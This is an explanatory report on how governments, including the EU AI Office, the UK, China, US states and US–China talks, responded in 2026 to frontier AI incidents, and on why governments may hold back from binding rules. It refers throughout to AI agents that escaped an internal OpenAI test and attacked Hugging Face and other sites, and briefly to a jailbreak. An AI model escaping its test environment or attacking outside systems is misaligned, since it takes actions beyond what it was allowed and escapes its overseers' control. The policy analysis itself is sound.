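The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, tell a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could probably afford the maximum fine of €300 million, so losing the EU market is the more serious threat.

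The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Commission distinguishes simple requests from those it makes by formal decision, so it seems to have begun with the milder option. The requests came three weeks after the powers took effect and went to providers of general-purpose models, not just to the companies whose agents had escaped, so they were probably prompted more by the powers taking effect than by the Hugging Face breach.

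The escapes did prompt later steps by the European Commission. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, convened a panel of scientific experts and cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told journalists in Lisbon a month later that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday. That was 6 November, 113 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's questions about the incidents to October, so the delay may have been a few weeks shorter.

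The Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason she gave, which no reporting duty can fix, is that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could worsen relations with Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against US companies.

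The Commission may find it hard to penalise the Hugging Face breach. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though it does cover tests in real-world conditions, and some lawyers conclude that it does not apply here. A Commission official disagreed, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could punish an escape but would have little basis for demanding a stronger test environment beforehand. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would let the Commission intervene earlier. Timing is another difficulty, because the attack ended 20 days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

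The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The delay does not affect the rules for general-purpose models.

### The United Kingdom

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. AISI can tell a developer what it has found, help fix any problems before release, and warn ministers. It cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay a launch. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the government will get access to models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

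Suppose, with invented numbers, that AISI recognises 80% of the dangerous models it tests and that developers heed 70% of its warnings. It would then prevent the release of 56% of those models. Perfect testing would raise the figure only to 70%, because developers would still ignore some warnings. The power to block releases would raise it to 80% without any improvement in testing. It would also help with models that developers never show to AISI, which this calculation leaves out.

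The case for staying voluntary is that companies may be more open with a body that cannot punish them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The MPs want to keep AISI as it is and create a separate regulator. Their proposed AI Safety and Security Bill would let the regulator require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and tests, prohibit a release and suspend a service, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Companies may still become less open with AISI, since they would expect its findings to reach the regulator. But the power to pause training and tests would cover the stage at which the OpenAI agents escaped, which the EU's rules may not.

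Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face breach. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she objected that the chair of a public research funder was staying on while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. On 12 October the government announced a package of defensive measures. According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), it includes minor changes to legislation and a new incident response.

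The prime minister, Andy Burnham, became personally involved at the end of November. A cyberattack had led the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools. That weekend AISI's directors also sent him *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). On 30 November he read MPs a passage in which the directors said they believed, with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought it reflected poorly on Burnham that the change had taken so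 long.

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would aim for human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also mentions £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services. A pending cybersecurity bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

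These measures mostly strengthen the potential victims of an attack. None of them requires frontier developers to do anything, even though Burnham spoke 137 days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

### China

China's main binding rules for this technology, the Interim Measures on generative AI, have been in force since August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures also ban certain content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system. They exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so they probably would not cover an AI's escape from an internal test. European rules may not cover one either.

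China addresses catastrophic AI risk mostly in guidance. A Chinese standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework, which is not law, lists loss of control and help with weapons among the dangers. The government has also included AI in its emergency-response planning.

These gaps may matter less in China than they would in Britain, because the Chinese state has many ways to put pressure on a domestic company and could probably stop one without an AI law. It isn't publicly known to have done so over catastrophic risk, though it might not announce it if it had. The state has less power over a model once the company publishes its weights for anyone to download. The British MPs note that Chinese developers increasingly do this, and that such models are hard to control afterwards.

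### The US–China dialogue

The US and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former US officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, so safety was not the only reason to take part. China's commerce ministry announced that the first session took place in September as part of existing trade negotiations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

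After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders also agreed to set up a safety channel. Shortly before their next meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and create a direct line for serious incidents. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he was still describing the direct line as an aim.

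The main result came at Shenzhen on 19 November, when Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. He described the agreement to CNBC the next day, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He gave two different promises, that humans will be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI will not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second would still allow autonomous weapons in smaller operations. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how it would work. China's state news agency reported a vaguer aim, that the two countries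 should work together to keep AI under human control.

*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He named no specific rule. After two months, the dialogue had produced one spoken understanding about military use and nothing binding on frontier developers in either country. A working incident line would still be worth having, because a government that knows the cause of an attack is less likely to blame its rival for another country's runaway agents.

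### US states

California has regulated frontier developers more directly than Congress has. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the state can learn about these risks before a model's release. But most of the law's incident categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the Hugging Face breach may not have counted. The law also gives no official the power to halt a model.

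New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will impose similar duties and require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Laws of this kind depend heavily on what developers choose to tell the state. Two California bills addressed that weakness. SB 813 proposed that private bodies recognised by the state should certify models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Congress may also override state laws, as the White House has urged.

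Many states have little expertise to draw on. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports. The reports stressed benefits more than risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and vaguely. They cover AI in general, so they are weak evidence about how a state would treat a dangerous frontier model, but they do suggest that California is unusual.

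### Why the records differ

The table includes the US federal government for comparison.

| Government | Binding power over frontier models | Use by early December 2026 | Prompt for the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Export controls and other existing law | One order, for 18 days | A reported jailbreak |
| European Union | Evaluation, market restriction, fines | Requests for information | Agents that escaped from tests |
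| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier AI | None | Attack on a ministry and AISI's letter |
| China | Security assessment of public services | Routine, mainly over content | A company's plan to offer a service |
| California | Disclosure and incident reporting | In force since January | Passed before the 2026 incidents |
| New York | Disclosure and incident reporting | Begins in January 2027 | Passed before the 2026 incidents |

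One explanation is that governments behave differently when they host frontier developers. A company can't easily defy the government of the country where its staff and assets are, and Anthropic obeyed the June order on the day it arrived. The host also has more to lose from restrictions, in tax revenue, jobs and military advantage. Hosting therefore makes action easier but less attractive. This fits the federal government's record of acting forcefully once and otherwise relying on consent. California fits less well, because it passed a binding law before Washington did, even though it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

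Institutions explain how and how quickly governments respond better than they explain whether governments respond at all. The Commerce Department could use export controls at once because they already existed. The Commission had to wait for powers that the EU had scheduled two years earlier, and must now go through requests and proceedings before it can impose a penalty. But institutions can't explain why successive British governments have not passed a frontier AI bill, since a British government with a majority in the Commons can pass a bill much more easily than a US president can.

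The remaining explanation is competition between countries. The Trump administration, for example, cites the race with China as a reason to oppose restrictions. California doesn't conduct foreign policy, which may be why it could legislate even though the companies are based there. The US order in June also fits this explanation, because it targeted foreign users.

Governments with no realistic chance of winning such a race also favour adoption. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 to study how politicians talk about AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% concerned investment and support for adoption, and 21.8% concerned regulation or restriction. Parties in government leaned further towards adoption than opposition parties, even after the researchers accounted for party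 family and country. The study suggests that being in office makes politicians keener on AI whether or not their country builds it, though the speeches concern jobs and politicians might talk differently about loss of control.

There are too few governments, and too many differences between them, to isolate one cause. Competition seems to explain most of Washington's reluctance. Washington is still the government best placed to stop a US company, because it hosts the company. If the EU drops the proceedings after US threats over trade, its dependence on the US will have mattered more than its legal power.

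### States that host no frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier AI developer. Short of sabotage, their governments can affect developers elsewhere only through market access, the supply of chips, or diplomacy.

A threat to close a market works if the market is worth more to the company than the cost of complying. Suppose a developer makes $5 billion a year in profit and a safety rule would cost it $300 million a year. A country that supplies 2% of that profit, or $100 million, can't enforce the rule because the developer would save money by leaving, but a bloc that supplies 20%, or $1 billion, can. Smaller countries can avoid this problem by copying a larger market's rules, since a company that already complies there has little extra to pay.

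Italy showed in 2023 that a single country can win modest changes from an AI company. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The service returned about a month later with new privacy notices and age checks. Those changes cost OpenAI little, but delaying a flagship model would be expensive.

Closing a market also doesn't stop a developer from using a system internally, or stop agents from attacking across borders. Punto Informatico lists Australian sites among the agents' targets. The Australian government was told about the breach of a Medicare portal months after it happened, and a hearing followed in October. A government in that position has to rely on the developer to notice the breach and report it promptly.

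Chips offer more leverage, but to very few countries. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could slow the training of future systems by cutting supply, but this would not shut down existing models. Both governments depend on the United States for security, so they are unlikely to impose a ban against its wishes.

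Other states also depend on the country that hosts an AI developer. The US order in June cut off Anthropic's customers abroad, and their governments had no part in the decision. That gives other states a reason to want a say in what the host does.

Britain is trying to gain one through diplomacy. It is a partial exception among these states because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to a US company. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, has also called for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Expertise gives Britain something to bargain with that most countries lack, but a compact that restrains frontier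 developers would need the consent of the governments that host them. At Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

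## Why might a government that sees the danger not act?

A government can receive credible warnings about AI and still impose no binding rules. Economics and political science offer at least five explanations: officials can't check what developers tell them, the industry is better organised than the public, too many people can block a law, rival states fear falling behind, and the economy has come to depend on AI investment. Events in 2025 and 2026 support some of these explanations better than others. A government may also hold back because doing so serves the public.

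### Developers know more than regulators

Developers know more about their models than officials do, and in most countries they largely decide what to disclose. They might conceal a danger. Officials can also have trouble judging the warnings they do receive, because a company might exaggerate a danger to advertise how powerful its model is or to invite rules that smaller rivals can't afford.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The developer would warn them 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 50% of the time if it were not. After a warning, the officials should raise their estimate only to about 17%. If the warning came from an independent tester who was just as likely to warn about a dangerous model but raised false alarms only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 50%.

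Officials who distrust the source of a warning may reasonably do little, even when the warning is true. Independent tests and compulsory reports would give them stronger evidence to act on. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell that would make developers promptly report any loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards and unsafe self-improvement. A bill by Representative Deborah Ross would only make voluntary reporting easier.

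The public record of 2026 does not look like simple concealment. OpenAI named its own models as the Hugging Face attackers within five days of the first disclosure. But outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies did not disclose.

### Organised interests

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost one developer $300 million a year and be worth $10 a year to each of 330 million Americans. The public would gain $3.3 billion a year, 11 times the cost. But the developer would have reason to spend almost $300 million a year to defeat the rule, while few people would spend an afternoon campaigning for $10 a year, especially if they would get the money's worth anyway through other people's efforts.

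The economist George Stigler developed the idea of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. He thought industries often seek regulation because they can shape it to their own benefit, for example by keeping competitors out. A captured government may therefore pass rules as well as refuse them. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page discuss Stigler's theory alongside that of the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who thought business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when a dispute is narrow and few people are watching.

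More than 500 organisations lobbied Washington on AI in the first half of 2025, almost twice as many as in 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying, nearly double what it spent a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple, according to Financial Times figures in Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). But the Financial Times had earlier put OpenAI's spending for the first half of 2025 at $1.8 million, which is too high for 2026 to be a near doubling, so one of the two reports is probably wrong.

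Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter, when Nvidia ($2.2 million), Anthropic ($2.1 million) and OpenAI ($1.5 million) all set company records. These sums are ordinary for large technology companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, told the Financial Times that AI companies were lobbying as much to deter regulation as to win government support. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that the amounts spent don't show whether lobbying changed any decision, or even which side a company took. OpenAI, for instance, lobbied for protection from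 antitrust law when companies share information, which could help developers coordinate on safety or limit competition.

Much more money went into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants light federal rules, released its first candidate ads in December 2025 (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's main group, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

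Olson's theory would not have predicted that the side asking for regulation would spend more. But much of that side's money came from Anthropic, a frontier developer, rather than from the public, and Stigler's theory is a reason to look closely at which rules Anthropic wants.

The spending had mixed results. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17, but Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats. It spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and he lost a House primary in June even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In the general election, two committees linked to the industry spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in heavily Republican South Carolina, but she lost. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought its money would do more there, according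 to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Schattschneider's theory would also predict that money does more in primaries, since they attract less attention.

The industry's richest donors have favoured the president's party. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Elon Musk, whose company xAI signed the White House Accord, spent more than $445 million on the elections. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, is a venture capitalist.

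These ties make capture plausible, but donors also give to politicians who already agree with them. The industry has lost some important fights, too. It failed to persuade Congress to bar states from regulating AI, and it could not prevent the June order against Anthropic.

### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose refusal can stop a change in policy. In his theory, policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and their preferences are further apart.

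Suppose a scale of regulation runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban), and current policy is at 2. Each veto player accepts a new policy only if it is closer to their ideal than the current one is. If the House wants 7, the decisive senator wants 5 and the president wants 3, the House would accept anything above 2, the senator anything between 2 and 8, and the president only something between 2 and 4. Any new law therefore has to fall between 2 and 4. Adding a fourth veto player who wanted 6 would make no difference, because that player would accept anything the president would. A president who was content with 2 would block any change.

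NDTV Profit notes that a determined opponent of regulation can stop or dilute a federal law more easily than supporters can pass one.

The same obstacles protect existing rules, including the state AI laws that the industry wanted Congress to override. But bills can sometimes get the 60 votes that most need in the Senate. On 9 November, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that also addresses data centres' effect on energy prices, according to Crowell & Moring.

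Veto players therefore explain the fate of the safety bills fairly well. They don't explain why the Trump administration has rarely used its existing powers, since the Commerce Department didn't need anyone's vote in June. They also don't explain why Britain has no frontier AI law.

### Rivalry between states

Axios describes AI companies' reluctance to slow down as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would benefit from a general slowdown but anyone who pauses alone risks falling behind. States can face the same problem. In the invented example below, two states, A and B, each choose between restraining their developers and racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

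| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If government B restrains its developers, government A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by restraining its own. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained their developers.

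Verification can change this. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a state that secretly races in time for the other state to start racing too, in which case each gets a payoff of 1. The expected payoff from cheating is then 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. With these payoffs, any chance of detection above one third makes cheating unattractive.

Fear of a shared disaster can have a similar effect. Suppose a disaster would lower each state's payoff by 20, with a 10% chance of happening if one state races and a 12% chance if both do. Racing alone then has an expected payoff of 4 − 2 = 2, also less than 3. The table shows A's payoff in all three cases.

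| A's choice | B's choice | Original game | With verification | With a shared disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Restrain | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Restrain | Race | 0 | 0.8 | −2 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 1 | −1.4 |

In both altered games, each state prefers restraint if it expects the other to choose it too. But a state that is sure its rival will race still does better by racing, so fear of disaster doesn't guarantee restraint, and the states also need some trust. With verification, A should choose restraint if it thinks the chance that B will do so is more than one in eight. In the disaster game without verification, that chance must be more than three in eight. Restraint is better whatever B does only if a second racer adds a lot of danger. For example, if the chance of disaster with two racers were 20%, racing against a racing rival would be worth −3 and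 restraint −2.

Whether a government acts depends on what its leaders believe about the disaster. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying the world a hoax, and a president who believes that will think the original game describes the situation. Many of the scientists and executives who called for a slowdown think the situation is closer to the disaster game. This disagreement is one reason calls for international cooperation have achieved little so far. Another is that the United States and China have not announced any way to verify that the other is holding back.

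The example also covers only a single choice. States that deal with each other for years can punish cheating later, which makes restraint easier to sustain, but only if they can detect the cheating.

### Dependence on AI investment

Companies can influence a government without lobbying it. Voters hold politicians responsible for jobs and growth, so politicians hesitate to do anything that might frighten investors. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

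AI has given the US government more reason to worry that regulation would hurt the stock market. By the end of 2025 AI was a major driver of the market, Gold reported, and Nvidia had become the first company worth $5 trillion. If companies that depend on AI made up 30% of a share index, a rule that cut their value by 10% would lower the index by 3%. Savers would notice that loss at once, but nobody would notice a disaster that the rule had prevented. Governments would also collect less capital gains tax.

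Data centres provide some evidence against this at the local level. In a survey earlier in 2026, more Americans thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than bad. Yet large majorities of voters in November, including most Republicans, opposed having one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many communities were willing to give up the tax revenue.

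A national government has more to lose than a county when investment leaves, because a county's lost investment may only move to the next county. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) links the backlash to Google's plan to spend $15 billion on data centres in Malaysia. Spending programmes could deepen the government's dependence on the industry. Senator Mark Warner has proposed to pay for retraining workers with revenue connected to AI data centres, which would give the people who benefit a stake in the industry's growth.

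This explanation is the hardest of the five to test, because a politician who fears how markets will react may drop a proposal before anyone hears of it. No public evidence shows that a particular safety rule was dropped for this reason.

### Do governments follow public opinion?

Polls suggest that most Americans want AI rules. Gold reported that in a September 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In NBC's exit poll in November 2026, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. In another exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring.

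Other issues mattered more to voters than AI. About nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to exit polls from CBS News (2026). The AI polls also measure unease better than support for any particular law, since someone who opposes a nearby data centre may be worried about electricity bills rather than rogue agents. The Democratic victory is not clear evidence of what voters thought about AI either, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections.

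Gilens and Page tried to find out whether such opinions change policy in the United States in general. They examined 1,779 proposed policy changes from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, whom they called affluent, and measured how many powerful interest groups took each side. Then they checked whether the government had made the change within four years of the survey.

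"Testing Theories of American Politics" compared how well the preferences of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups predicted US policy. Middle-income support had a coefficient of 0.64 when considered alone, but in a model with all three influences its coefficient fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that model, the coefficient was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other influences held constant, a proposal had about a 30% chance of being adopted whether few or most middle-income people supported it. When support among affluent people rose from 20% to 80%, the chance rose from 18% to 45%.

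If this is right, the polls on AI may not matter much unless affluent people or organised groups agree with them. But middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, which makes their separate influence hard to measure. Bashir (2015) ran simulations in which middle-income opinion had a substantial effect, and the method still often estimated that effect as almost zero. Gilens disputes these simulations because Bashir discarded about 95% of the datasets he generated, and those he kept had unusually weak links between middle-income opinion and policy.

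Bashir's simpler count is more persuasive. He found only 185 proposals on which rich and middle-income Americans took opposite sides, and the middle-income group got its way on 47% of them. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) examined the same cases and counted 98 wins for the rich and 87 for the middle.

Despite this near-tie, the rich had a small advantage. Only 60 of the 185 proposals passed, and the middle more often opposed change. If proposals had passed at the same rate whichever group supported them, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87. But proposals only the rich favoured passed 37% of the time, against 26% for those only the middle favoured.

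Getting the policies you want is also different from influencing them. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns found that policy ends up about where it would be if officials represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens objected in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that people can get what they want because others with power happen to want it too. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) has since argued that policy reflects the general public's preferences, even after accounting for interest groups.

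Enns also makes a point that matters more for AI, because billionaires supply much of the industry's political money. A family at the 90th percentile of income earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two schoolteachers might earn together in Bakersfield, California, so data on such families can't show how much influence billionaires have.

The data do show that the US government changes policy slowly, even when most people want the change. Changes favoured by 80% of the public happened within four years only about 43% of the time, and Bashir found that changes favoured by 80% of affluent people happened 52% of the time. Gallup's 80% figure dates from September 2025, so the lack of a federal safety law 15 months later is not unusual and is only weak evidence of capture.

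### The case for restraint

A government may hold back because it doubts that new rules would help. Experts have raised false alarms about AI before. In 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked AI-powered misinformation as the world's greatest short-term threat, but such misinformation had little effect on that year's US election. The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, argues that it was not a serious problem in 2026 either. A government that had rushed to control online speech in 2024 would have restricted a basic freedom for little benefit. A mistaken rule can also be hard to repeal once companies and officials have organised their work around it.

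Rules may also entrench the companies that already lead. A $10 million audit costs a developer with $10 billion in revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but it costs one with $50 million 20%. If such costs drove out smaller developers, those that remain would face less competition and have more power, which is itself a danger if AI becomes very powerful. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as the AI Kill Switch Act does with its $500 million revenue threshold, but the largest companies will lobby over where the threshold is set.

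In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because people and institutions needed time to adopt them. They argue that AI's abilities may improve quickly while its effects arrive slowly enough for ordinary institutions to adjust. They want governments to strengthen society's defences, for example against cyberattacks. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few trusted organisations because this would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if the controls failed.

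This is a serious argument against licences and bans. A government that followed it would still be addressing the danger, because better defences work against attackers whether or not they use AI, and against models from countries that US law cannot reach.

The normal-technology view is weakest on danger that arises inside a developer. Slow adoption protects the public from a product that hospitals and banks have yet to install, but it offers less protection from agents that escape during a company's own tests, as OpenAI's did in July, because those agents can do harm before anyone has adopted them. Defenders of the view can answer that the breach did limited damage and that better security could have prevented it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that answer holds for more capable models.

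### Telling restraint from capture

A government that holds back because the evidence is weak should try to get better evidence. It would pay for independent tests, require incident reports from companies, and announce in advance which findings would change its mind. A government captured by the industry would avoid collecting evidence that might oblige it to act. The Trump administration has taken some steps to get better evidence, arranging early access to new models and ordering a review of how officials learn of incidents. But it left early access voluntary and has not said which findings would lead it to impose binding rules.

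How a federal government treats state AI laws can also help show whether its inaction comes from uncertainty or industry capture. A government that isn't sure how to regulate AI has a reason to let states experiment, because it can learn from their mistakes. It might still override state laws that conflict with each other, but it should then replace them with federal rules. Overriding state safety laws without replacing them would suggest capture more than uncertainty.

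A government acting in good faith should also treat companies alike, whatever their politics. In June the Commerce Department suspended the models of Anthropic, which funds the campaign for stricter rules. The administration did much less in public about the Hugging Face breach, which involved OpenAI, whose president is a major Republican donor. The difference is suspicious, but two cases are too few to establish favouritism, and there are innocent explanations. Anthropic's model was already on sale to foreigners, so export controls were an obvious tool, while OpenAI's test was internal and had ended before anyone disclosed it. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

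Researchers could learn more from how politicians behave after they receive AI money. Simply voting as donors wish doesn't prove influence, because donors choose sympathetic candidates. Early examples don't suggest that the money buys obedience. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. The new Congress will provide many more cases. Capture will become the more likely explanation if members who received industry money oppose independent audits while colleagues from similar districts who received none support them, especially if the funded members had supported audits before.

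## Would a visible disaster make governments act?

Many people who expect governments to regulate AI think something will have to go badly wrong first. A warning shot is a visible AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could move governments to act. It could weaken several obstacles at once, because officials would no longer have to take a developer's word for the danger and voters would pay more attention. But past disasters have had uneven effects. Some led to strong laws within months, while COVID-19, which killed millions, changed the rules for risky virus research only slowly.

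### How disasters change policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard theory of policy change. He described three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, experts and campaigners develop solutions. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. Policy can change when the three come together during a brief "policy window". According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the strongest proposals are already well thought out, technically viable and easy to put into practice.

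A disaster can open a policy window by forcing a problem onto the agenda. Kingdon called this a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, later narrowed the idea to events that are sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of harm to come. The harm has to centre on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers have to learn of the event at almost the same time. He called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract.

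*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviews what makes disasters more likely to prompt government action. Suddenness helps, partly because officials can blame chance instead of themselves. Severe or widespread harm also helps, as does an account of the event that narrows the possible solutions. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 had these features. It broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

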